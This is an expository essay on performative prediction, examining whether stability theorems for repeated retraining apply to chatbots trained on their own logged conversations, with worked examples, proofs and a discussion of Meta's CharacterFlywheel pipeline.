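# Whether performative prediction stability results apply to retrained language models

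## How a chatbot comes to be trained on data it has shaped

Performative prediction is the part of machine-learning theory about models whose release changes the data they later receive. For example, an election poll can move voters, and a traffic app that recommends an empty road can fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) described this old observation mathematically. Its leading example is a bank whose estimate of a borrower's risk sets the interest rate, which in turn changes the risk. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a developer who keeps refitting a model to the latest data will reach one that refitting no longer changes.

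Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, lists chatbots with polls, credit scores and recommendations as systems whose output people react to. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes probabilities for the next word of a text. Developers usually train the model first on a very large body of text, and then on example conversations and human judgements of replies. The previous version of a chatbot influences the training data most directly in the second stage, because its users can supply the conversations and judgements.

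### One turn of the loop

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in unusual detail. The company built fifteen successive versions of a model for social chat, in which users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger talk to AI characters. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed between August 2024 and April 2025, close to one a month.

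Each cycle starts when Meta releases a new version. Meta logs millions of interactions with it, along with whether users wrote again within ten minutes, gave a thumbs up, or asked for a different reply. Because that is too much to train on, the team filters the log for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicate prompts, and adjusts the mix so that opening exchanges make up at least a tenth of the sample and no single character supplies more than 3% of it. Annotators then read conversations from the sample and rank alternative replies or rewrite bad ones. Meta trains candidate models on the result, tests them offline, and runs the most promising one against the current version for a week, typically on a tenth of the traffic each. Once a candidate is live, its conversations enter the next log.

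In one comparison, the team trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and, separately, on prompts from older versions' traffic. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more engagement depth, a measure of how much people use the product once they use it at all. A developer in Meta's position therefore has a commercial reason to keep training on recent traffic. It is hard to judge how typical this pipeline is, because Nie and colleagues themselves call the development of conversational models largely opaque, and a coding assistant may learn from quite different material.

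### Imitation and reward

The simpler use of such data is imitation. For each logged prompt, Meta has a model write several replies, scores them automatically, and keeps the best one if it clears a threshold. The next model then trains to reproduce the kept replies, just as it earlier trained to reproduce ordinary text. For every update, Meta rebuilds this set from the most recent traffic.

The other use goes through a reward model, which is a model fitted to human ratings or choices so that it can score new replies without a human present. Meta's version assigns each reply a number r, and fits those numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

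$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Imitation can only train a chatbot towards replies that some model or annotator has already written. Training with a reward model removes that limit because it reinforces whatever scores higher, including kinds of reply that no rater ever judged, where the score is little better than a guess. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

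How direct the loop is also depends on whose judgement the reward model encodes. Meta found user signals noisy and took its main reward from annotators. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only to choose replies for the model to imitate. A developer that fed thumbs-up data straight into the reward would create a more direct loop than the one Nie and colleagues describe.

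### What the released model changes in the next log

The released model can affect the requests, replies and ratings in the log, and the evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a constructed example of how a model's answers can change the requests it receives. An old and a new model both produce usable email drafts for 90% of routine requests, but the old model's usable drafts are mostly generic and the new model's are mostly excellent. Users who receive an excellent draft return with something harder, such as a message raising a concern about the team's direction, while those who receive a generic one return with another routine request. Starting from 100 users each, the old model then receives 80 routine and 10 hard requests, and the new model receives 10 routine and 80 hard. The new model produces usable drafts for 70% of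 hard requests, compared with the old model's 30%, yet its overall success rate in the second round is lower (72.2% against 83.3%) because far more of its requests are hard. A developer who trained on the two models' logs would therefore be training on two very different mixes of requests.

Real users seem to adapt less readily than this. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that their habits were very stable. The complexity of an individual's messages rose by 6–10%. The change across the whole user base was about three times as large, and it came from newcomers who behaved differently from earlier adopters. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similar stability in about 140,000 sessions from a public log, where people's ways of phrasing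 a request settled within a handful of conversations. But they also found that users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started experimenting again. That result is correlational, and those users chose when to move.

I read these two studies as suggesting only that existing users change their requests slowly, that a visibly different model may temporarily weaken their habits, and that much of the change in a log comes from changes in who uses the chatbot. A change in the mix of newcomers is an effect of the model only if the model attracted them, which the Copilot data do not establish. Departures can also change the log, because people whom a chatbot serves badly may stop using it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a "sampling feedback loop" in which some groups supply less data in each round of training and can eventually disappear from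 the data.

A released model's effect on the replies in its log follows from how logging works, so no behavioural study is needed to establish it. The model wrote those replies, and users can only reward a reply it gave. Similarly, a bank's records show repayment only for the loans it approved. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback in "self-evolving" language models, where the current model guides which prompts and responses the system generates and keeps. Developers can weaken the link between a model and its training data. Meta's annotators rewrite poor replies, and some of the candidates for imitation come from a larger model that the public never uses. However, Meta developed that larger model through the same process, so it is less independent than it might appear.

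The effect on ratings is the least clear. Someone who has read a hundred replies in one style may come to see it as the standard or may grow sick of it, and these would push the next model in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on "criteria drift", the finding that people's standards of quality shift as they see more model output. Meta's records are suggestive but inconclusive. A reward model trained on annotations up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 56–58% from the three later batches. These figures are for annotators reading finished conversations. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, agreement on later batches was close to chance. The drop could mean that annotators' tastes changed, or that they applied the same tastes to new kinds of reply. I lean towards the second explanation because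 a reward model trained on all four batches reached 73–75% on each of them, which would be difficult if annotators had reversed their standards. Ordinary users may behave differently, since they have no guidelines and these annotators worked to nearly constant ones.

### Stable models and optimal models

Performative prediction represents all of these effects with a single object, the distribution map. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results when a developer deploys the model with parameters θ. For a chatbot, D(θ) would cover the requests, replies and ratings together. The basic framework doesn't specify how deployment affects the data, but it assumes that the map has no memory. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), explains that this means deploying the same model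 at any time produces the same data. Habits that persist after a model is replaced make this assumption somewhat less realistic.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, the penalty that model θ incurs on a data point z. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution. Here the distribution moves with the model, and the quantity of interest becomes the performative risk,

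$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining does not minimise this. It takes the data from the last deployed model, θₜ, holds them fixed, and finds the best fit:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk, and neither property implies the other.

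Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. A forecaster sees a signal x, equally likely here to be +1 or −1, and announces a probability of heads of ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μx does not depend on the forecast and εθx is the forecast's effect on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the announced probability. Here μ and ε are both 0.2.

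A forecaster who ignores the feedback uses θ = μ = 0.2. After deployment, though, the data follow μ + εθ = 0.24, so the next fit is 0.24, the one after that 0.248, then 0.2496. The sequence closes in on the stable value μ/(1−ε) = 0.25. To find the optimum, write out the performative risk, which works out as

$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

and minimise it. The answer is μ/(1−2ε) = 0.333.

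| Model | θ | Announced chance of heads when x = +1 | Actual chance once deployed | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecaster predicts the coin's probabilities exactly. The optimal forecaster is off by more than six percentage points but has a lower loss, because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Retraining would undo it, because the best fit to the optimal forecaster's data is θ = 0.267. This looks like an improvement, with a loss of 0.1789 on those data, but deploying it changes the coin again and its loss becomes 0.1860, worse than before retraining.

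### Why a stable chatbot need not be a good one

In the coin example, the stable model's loss is only 0.0042 above the optimum, but the gap is not always so small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining leads to the worst available model. In one numerical version, the data consist of a single value z = 0.75θ, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and θ may lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Refitting to the data of a deployed model θ gives 0.75θ, so each round takes the model a quarter of the remaining way to zero, and zero is the only stable point. But on its own data a model's loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Each round of retraining therefore lowers the loss on the current data but leads to a model with a higher loss on the data it produces itself.

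Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas back and take that as confirmation. A developer can check stability by refitting the model on its own data and seeing whether anything changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. The current model's log does not contain this information.

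Suppose a chatbot is poor at long, delicate writing tasks. Its users find this out and ask for short routine emails instead. The log fills with these emails, the next version fits them well, and users have no reason to try anything else. The chatbot may then fit the habits it taught its users as well as any model could, while the developer may never discover a model they would have found far more useful. Even a live trial could miss the better model at first because, as Li notes, users may have learned from the old model not to ask for the thing that has improved.

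An optimal chatbot would not necessarily be a good one either, because optimality depends on the loss the developer chose. If success is measured as in Li's email example, a model can raise its score by nudging people towards easier requests. That would be the same kind of steering as in the coin example, and few users would want it.

Still, retraining can at best reach stability, and the best-known theorem in the field guarantees this when the loss is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak. Few dispute that chatbots influence their data. Evidence is needed on how strongly, and in which direction, a release changes the requests, replies and ratings used to train the next one, and on whether a chatbot repeatedly retrained on them converges, oscillates or diverges.

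## The original theorem on repeated retraining

In the coin example, each refit took the forecaster four-fifths of the remaining way to the stable value of 0.25, because the coin's bias moved only a fifth as far as the forecast did. A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues extends this reasoning to models with any number of parameters and to many losses besides squared error. It depends on how far the data move when the model changes, how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.

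### The assumptions

Measuring how far the data move requires a distance between two distributions. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, or earth mover's distance. Imagine each distribution as a heap of earth that is higher where data are more common. W₁ is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Moving a tenth of the data by three units costs 0.3, and so does moving all of the data by 0.3. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

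$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. In the coin example, changing θ by 0.1 changes the chance of heads by 0.02. This means moving 2% of the outcomes by one unit, between tails (0) and heads (1), so ε is 0.2.

The next assumption concerns the shape of the loss. Write ∇ℓ for its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, for every data point z,

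$$\ell(z;\theta) \ge \ell(z;\theta') + \nabla\ell(z;\theta')^{\top}(\theta-\theta') + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2.$$

The first two terms on the right describe the flat surface that touches the loss at θ′. The third term requires the loss to rise above that surface at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ, so the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Plain convexity is the case γ = 0, which also allows straight slopes and a flat bottom.

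Finally, the loss is β-jointly smooth if its gradient never changes abruptly, whether the parameters change or the data do:

$$\|\nabla\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla\ell(z;\theta')\| \le \beta\|\theta-\theta'\|, \qquad \|\nabla\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\| \le \beta\|z-z'\|.$$

The rest of the argument relies mainly on the second inequality, which limits how much a given shift in the data can change the gradient of the loss. For the coin's squared loss, γ and β are both 2.

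### The theorem and its proof

Let G(θ) be the model that a developer gets by fitting exactly to the data that θ produces. Under the three assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that for all θ and θ′

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, θ_PS, and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

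$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

Later papers write ρ for the ratio εβ/γ. In the coin example ρ is 0.2, and the forecaster's distance from the stable value was 0.05, then 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004. Each distance is 0.2 times the previous one, which is the largest the bound allows.

The proof compares two models that a developer might deploy, θ and θ′. After deploying θ′, the developer refits and obtains G(θ′). This model minimizes the average loss on the data D(θ′), so the average gradient there is zero. The proof then keeps the model at G(θ′) but replaces the data with D(θ). By sensitivity, the data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. By smoothness, each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β. The new average gradient at G(θ′) therefore has size at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

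The curvature of the loss limits how far the bottom of the bowl can have moved as a result. In a γ-strongly convex bowl, the gradient at a distance s from the bottom is at least γs. The new bottom is G(θ), so

$$\gamma\,\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \text{gradient at } G(\theta') \;\le\; \varepsilon\beta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Dividing by γ gives the first part of the theorem. (If the best fit lies on the edge of the permitted range, its gradient need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same inequality.) The shift in the data moves the lowest point of the loss, and the curvature limits how far it moves. If the curvature is large enough relative to the shift, retraining brings any two different models closer together. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer while leaving both unchanged. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees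 that a stable model exists and that repeated retraining converges to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why convexity alone is not enough. Refitting lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model can raise the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the change in parameters. If the loss is strongly convex, the reduction from refitting is also at least proportional to that square, and the condition on ε makes it large enough to outweigh the increase. A loss that is only convex can have linear or flat regions, where this guarantee does not hold.

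Convergence can be fast or very slow, depending on ρ. The theorem guarantees that the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a factor of 100 within seven rounds at ρ = 0.5, 44 rounds at ρ = 0.9, and 459 rounds at ρ = 0.99. Meta released new versions of its social chatbot about once a month, and at that pace 44 rounds would take more than three and a half years. The theorem also assumes that the distribution map stays the same throughout, which would be hard to defend over such a period.

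### Gradient steps and finite data

The theorem assumes that the developer finds the exact best fit each time. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse repeated gradient descent, in which the developer takes one step downhill on the current data and then deploys the result:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}[\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)].$$

Here η is the step size. If the parameters have a permitted range, the method moves any step that leaves it back to the nearest permitted point. For η no larger than 2/(β+γ), the sequence converges to the same unique stable model if

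$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(\beta+\gamma)(1+1.5\,\eta\beta)}.$$

This condition is stricter than the one for exact retraining. If β and γ are both 1, exact retraining converges for any ε below 1, but the guarantee for gradient descent requires ε below 0.2 at the largest permitted step size and below about 0.5 for very small steps. Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether this gap reflects a real difference between the two procedures or only a limitation of their proof.

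A later version of the result covers updates that each use a single new data point. Farina and Perdomo (2026) summarise it in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If ρ < 1 and the step sizes are suitable, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates.

Developers also have only a sample of the data that a model produces. For this case, Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β), half the original limit, and data in which extreme values are very rare. They show that retraining then comes within a distance δ of the stable model and stays there, with probability at least 1 − p, if the sample in round t has size

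$$n_t = O\!\left(\frac{1}{(\varepsilon\delta)^{k}}\,\log\frac{t}{p}\right),$$

where k is the number of dimensions of a data point. The factor of a half appears because the proof lets sampling error be as large as the real shift in the data. Outside the radius δ, retraining still brings the model closer despite this error. Inside it, the error may stop any further progress but cannot push the model back out.

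The exponent k makes this guarantee impractical for high-dimensional data. If εδ is 0.1, then 1/(εδ)ᵏ is a thousand for three-dimensional data and ten billion for ten-dimensional data, before constants and the logarithm. The number is so large because, in high dimensions, the earth mover's distance between a sample and its source shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. The formula also requires more data when the model has weaker influence, because the proof requires a sampling error no larger than εδ. This looks like a side effect of the proof, since weak influence should make retraining easier. Farina and Perdomo give the first guarantees for retraining with sample sizes that grow only polynomially, though for a mixture of models instead of a single one.

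### The distance between stable and optimal models

A stable model can be the worst available, as the example from Miller and colleagues showed, so convergence alone says little about quality. Perdomo and colleagues partly fill this gap with a bound that applies to every stable model and every optimal model, θ_PO:

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound assumes strong convexity and sensitivity, but not that ε is below γ/β.

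The proof again compares the curvature of the loss with the shift in the data. Let s be the distance between the two models. The stable model is the best fit to its own data, so the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γs²/2. Evaluating the optimal model on its own data instead can lower its loss by at most L_zεs, because the data shift by at most εs. This reduction must be at least as large as the gap, because the optimal model's loss on its own data cannot exceed the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Therefore γs²/2 ≤ L_zεs, which gives the bound.

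For the coin, the announced probabilities stay between 0 and 1 if θ is at most ½, so L_z is 1. The bound is then 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. In the example from Miller and colleagues, ε is 0.75 while γ, β and L_z are all 1. Since ρ is 0.75, the theorem guarantees convergence to the stable model at zero. The bound of 1.5 holds but excludes no permitted model, because they all lie within 1 of zero. The two optimal models are at −1 and 1, as far from the stable one as possible. The bound is therefore informative only when 2L_zε/γ is small compared with the range of permitted models.

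### What happens when an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the assumptions can be dropped. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y = εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero. If the deployed θ is positive, y is also positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, which moves the lowest point to θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. This happens for any ε above zero, because ε affects only how steep the line is, and its lowest point is always at one end.

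Another of their examples keeps strong convexity but gives the loss a sharp corner, where the gradient jumps and joint smoothness fails. Retraining then alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). The swings grow as the influence ε weakens, and at ε = 0.1 the second value is −5.

If the distribution map does not meet the theorem's sensitivity condition, there may be no stable model. Suppose a forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error (y − θ)². The outcome y is 1 if θ is below ½, and 0 otherwise. The best response to data of all ones is θ = 1, which produces all zeros, and the best response to all zeros is θ = 0, which produces all ones. No forecast is therefore the best fit to the data it produces. The forecast θ = ½ is optimal, with a loss of ¼, but retraining would immediately replace it with 0.

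Because the outcome jumps at ½, two forecasts on either side of it can be arbitrarily close while their outcomes differ by a whole unit, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo point out that such jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cut-off. They cite data from Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted probability below which students receive extra help.

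For any finite ε, by contrast, Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous and the permitted parameters form a closed and bounded set. When influence is strong but changes smoothly, the question is therefore whether a developer can reach a stable model.

### The direction of the feedback

The simplest way to see what happens on either side of the limit is to use squared loss and let the outcome be 1 + bθ. The constant 1 is the stable signal, the part of the target that does not depend on the deployed model, and b is the feedback coefficient. The best fit to this outcome is the outcome itself, so retraining follows

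$$\theta' = 1 + b\theta.$$

Perdomo and colleagues use this recursion with a positive b to show that their condition is tight, but b can also be negative. With squared loss, γ equals β, so ρ is the absolute value of b. The table shows the recursion for four values of b, starting each time from θ = 0.

| b | Stable value, 1/(1−b) | First models in the sequence | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|---|
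| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 from one side |
| −0.8 | 0.556 | 0, 1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.328 | Oscillates, with shrinking swings |
| −1.2 | 0.455 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 | Oscillates, with growing swings |
| 1.2 | −5 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 | Runs away upwards |

Subtracting the stable value θ* from both sides of the recursion gives θ′ − θ* = b(θ − θ*), so each release multiplies the distance from the stable value by b. This factor is the release multiplier, m. Here m equals b because every release is an exact refit to the last model's data. The loop converges when m is between −1 and 1. When b = −1, the sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. When b = 1, it increases by 1 at every release and has no stable value.

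Coefficients of 1.2 and −1.2 both give ρ = 1.2, so the theorem does not distinguish between them, but a developer would see different failures. A positive coefficient describes self-fulfilling predictions, such as a recommendation that brings a video more clicks. If it is above 1, each retrained model is further from the stable value than the last, on the same side. Self-negating predictions, such as a forecast of light traffic that draws drivers onto the road, have a negative coefficient. When it is below −1, each retraining overshoots the stable value by more than the one before.

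Suppose θ measures how elaborate a chatbot's replies are. Then b is positive if users who read elaborate replies come to expect them, and negative if they tire of them. A developer who knew only that user tastes respond strongly to the model could not tell whether to expect ever more elaborate replies or alternation between long-winded and terse versions. The probability that a chatbot behaves in a given way, unlike θ in the recursion, cannot grow without limit, so a runaway could end with the model almost always behaving in one way, and growing oscillation could end with it switching between extremes.

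The sign of the feedback also affects where the loop settles when it converges. Without feedback, the model would settle at 1. With b = 0.8 it settles at 5, and with b = −0.8 at 0.556. The two sequences converge at the same rate. If a developer saw successive versions change less and less, that would be good evidence that the loop was converging, but not that the final model would resemble what users wanted at the start.

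A real model has many parameters, and feedback may differ between them. Suppose that m is 0.5 for the tone of replies and 1.2 for their length, and that neither affects the other. The tone will settle, but the length will diverge. Because ρ is an upper limit across all directions, it must be at least 1.2 here, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either. The condition can therefore fail because of one narrow aspect of a model's behaviour.

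One remedy is to make the loss more sharply curved by adding a penalty on large parameters. With b = 1.2 and the loss ½(y − θ)², a penalty of ¼θ² changes the best fit to (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5. The release multiplier falls to 0.8, and the sequence converges to 3.33. But the outcome at that point is 5, so the model underestimates it at every release. The penalty makes retraining converge to the solution of a different problem rather than to the original stable value of −5.

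Perdomo and colleagues show that a well-chosen penalty can still help when influence is weak. If ε is below 1 and the parameters are bounded, it brings the performative risk to within an amount of order √ε/(1−ε) of the optimum, even if the original loss was not strongly convex. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, in general, such penalties may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

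### Finding a stable model when ρ exceeds 1

In the runaway example, retraining moves away from the stable value −5, but anyone who knows the recursion can find this value by solving a single equation. An efficient procedure that finds a stable model whenever one exists is very unlikely, because Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ slightly exceeds 1.

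PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The typical proof that one exists follows a path that must end at a solution, although the path may be exponentially long. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class efficiently. Despite long effort, nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

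The hardness result holds even with squared loss, data that depend on the parameters through a linear formula plus a constant, and parameters between 0 and 1. The limits on the parameters are essential, because without them one could find the stable model by solving a system of linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues count a model as approximately stable if moving to any other permitted model would reduce the loss by at most a tolerance τ, as estimated from the slope of the loss. Finding such a model is PPAD-hard even among problems where ρ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001.

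The idea behind the proof is simple. Take any hard problem of finding a point x that a function T leaves unchanged. Let the data produced by model x be

$$g(x) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,T(x),$$

where λ is small. The data are mostly a copy of the deployed model, with a slight push towards T(x), and the stable models are exactly the solutions of the original problem. Making λ smaller brings ρ as close to 1 as one likes. The price is that the push also becomes smaller, so the tolerance has to shrink with it. This is why the threshold depends on τ. If ρ exceeds 1 by no more than an amount of order τ⁴, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an approximately stable model efficiently.

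They also prove a result that relies on no unproven assumption about PPAD. If a developer can learn about the distribution map only by choosing a model, deploying it and refitting to the resulting data, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however the developer chooses each model. This setting is closer to a chatbot developer's position, since nobody can write down the distribution map for a population of users and each round requires a release.

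Both are worst-case results. They show that no general method works efficiently for every loop with ρ above 1, but a particular loop may still be easy, as the one-parameter recursion is. They also apply only to stability of a single model. Farina and Perdomo instead let the developer choose at random among several models, which can be stable together even when no single one is.

### The credit-scoring simulation

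Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated lender. They drew a sample of 18,357 borrowers from a larger public dataset, with ten features for each borrower. Roughly half of the sample had defaulted. The lender predicts default with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Applicants react by changing three of their features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many property loans they hold. An applicant shifts each of these features by −ε times its coefficient in the lender's model, which lowers the predicted risk but does not change whether the applicant defaults.

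A larger ε makes features easier to change. Since the features have unit variance, a coefficient of 0.01 shifts a feature by one standard deviation at ε = 100. Applicants start every round from their original features. WhyNot, the software package that contains the simulator, has an option to let changes accumulate instead, but the published experiments do not use it. The simulation therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption that the distribution map has no memory.

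The experiments used ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Exact retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Repeated gradient descent showed the same pattern but converged more slowly. In a version with only two features, retraining converged at ε = 25 to a stable model close to the optimal one. At ε = 100 it oscillated and never settled, as it would with a strongly negative feedback coefficient.

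Of the four values of ε in the main experiment, only 0.01 is small enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. The lender's loss includes a penalty that sets γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the guarantee holds only for ε below about 0.027. None of the four values met the stricter condition for gradient descent. If the two-feature version used the same penalty, retraining converged there with ε at roughly nine hundred times the limit.

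This is probably because γ includes only the curvature that the penalty guarantees for every possible data point. The average loss over thousands of real borrowers curves more sharply than this, and the applicants' reactions may change its slope less than the worst case allows. The examples that show the condition to be tight, such as the recursion with b = 1.2, were built so that every inequality in the proof holds with equality. For an ordinary dataset, retraining may still converge when ρ is above 1, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

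## Checking the theorem's assumptions against a language model

A retrained chatbot clearly fails several of the theorem's assumptions, but the loop may still be stable. The assumptions are sufficient for convergence, so when one fails, the theorem no longer guarantees it. Counterexamples from Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can then fail to converge on some problems, but in their lending simulation it converged far outside the range the theorem covers.

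### Many parameter settings for the same chatbot

Strong convexity requires the loss to have a single lowest point. Neural networks do not satisfy this, even with only two parameters. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero at u = v = 1, but also at u = 2, v = ½ and at u = v = −1. Halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), where the loss is ½. A convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not even convex.

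A language model has the same redundancy on a much larger scale. Its layers contain thousands of units, each of which computes a number and passes it on. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the probability of any reply. Just ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same probabilities.

Lee and Zrnic (2026) note in *Partially Performative Prediction* that only the average loss needs to be strongly convex, so the loss on an individual data point can be non-convex if other points compensate. Language models don't meet this slightly weaker assumption either, because swapping two units leaves the loss unchanged on every data point and therefore on average.

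Two training runs on the same log can thus return very different parameters, and the sequence of parameters need not converge. The theorem's conclusion about a unique stable parameter setting no longer follows, but the chatbot's replies could still converge, in which case users would not notice that the parameters had not. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) give some reason to hope for this in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, where they point out that common losses are usually convex in a network's predictions even when they are not convex in its parameters.

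Developers often penalise large weights, but this doesn't necessarily restore strong convexity. In the small network, the penalty would be (κ/2)(u² + v²), where κ sets its strength. With κ = 0.1, the best fits are u = v = 0.949 and u = v = −0.949, and both give an output of 0.9. The penalty rules out lopsided pairs such as 2 and ½, whose squares have a larger sum, but both mirror images remain because their squares are equal. Raising κ to 1 leaves a single best fit at u = v = 0, where the network outputs zero whatever the input.

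Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for penalties assumes the loss is already convex. Their penalty also pulls the parameters towards an initial model instead of towards zero. This would help in the small network, since a pull towards (1, 1) favours that solution over its mirror image and makes the loss bowl-shaped nearby. The theorem could then apply locally, if later versions stay close to the initial one. But the guaranteed curvature would be at most κ, so the theorem would apply only if the model had very little influence on the data.

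Some form of convexity seems essential. Farina and Perdomo's earlier work avoided most of the theorem's assumptions by letting a developer choose at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that without a convex loss, even a stable mixture of this kind may not exist. Its example uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, which is lowest when the model is as far as possible from the data. If the data copy the deployed model, every model or mixture has an alternative that would reduce its loss by at least ¼. Convergence itself therefore fails in this example, not just the proof of it. By contrast, when a language model is trained to reproduce text, the loss falls as the predicted probabilities approach those in the data.

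### Distance between parameters and distance between replies

The sensitivity ε compares how much the data change with how much the parameters change. Users see a model's replies, not its parameters, and the two can change by very different amounts. The mirror-image networks with parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.83 apart but give identical outputs, so users would behave the same way with either one.

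The opposite case, in which a small change in the parameters causes a large change in the output, is a bigger problem for the theorem. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, the network outputs 1. Raising v to 0.02 moves the parameters by only 0.01 but raises the output to 2. Suppose users react weakly, so that the data move a tenth as much as the output. The data then move by 0.1, ten times as far as the parameters, so ε must be at least 10. If nothing limits the weights, this ratio has no upper limit and no finite ε is large enough.

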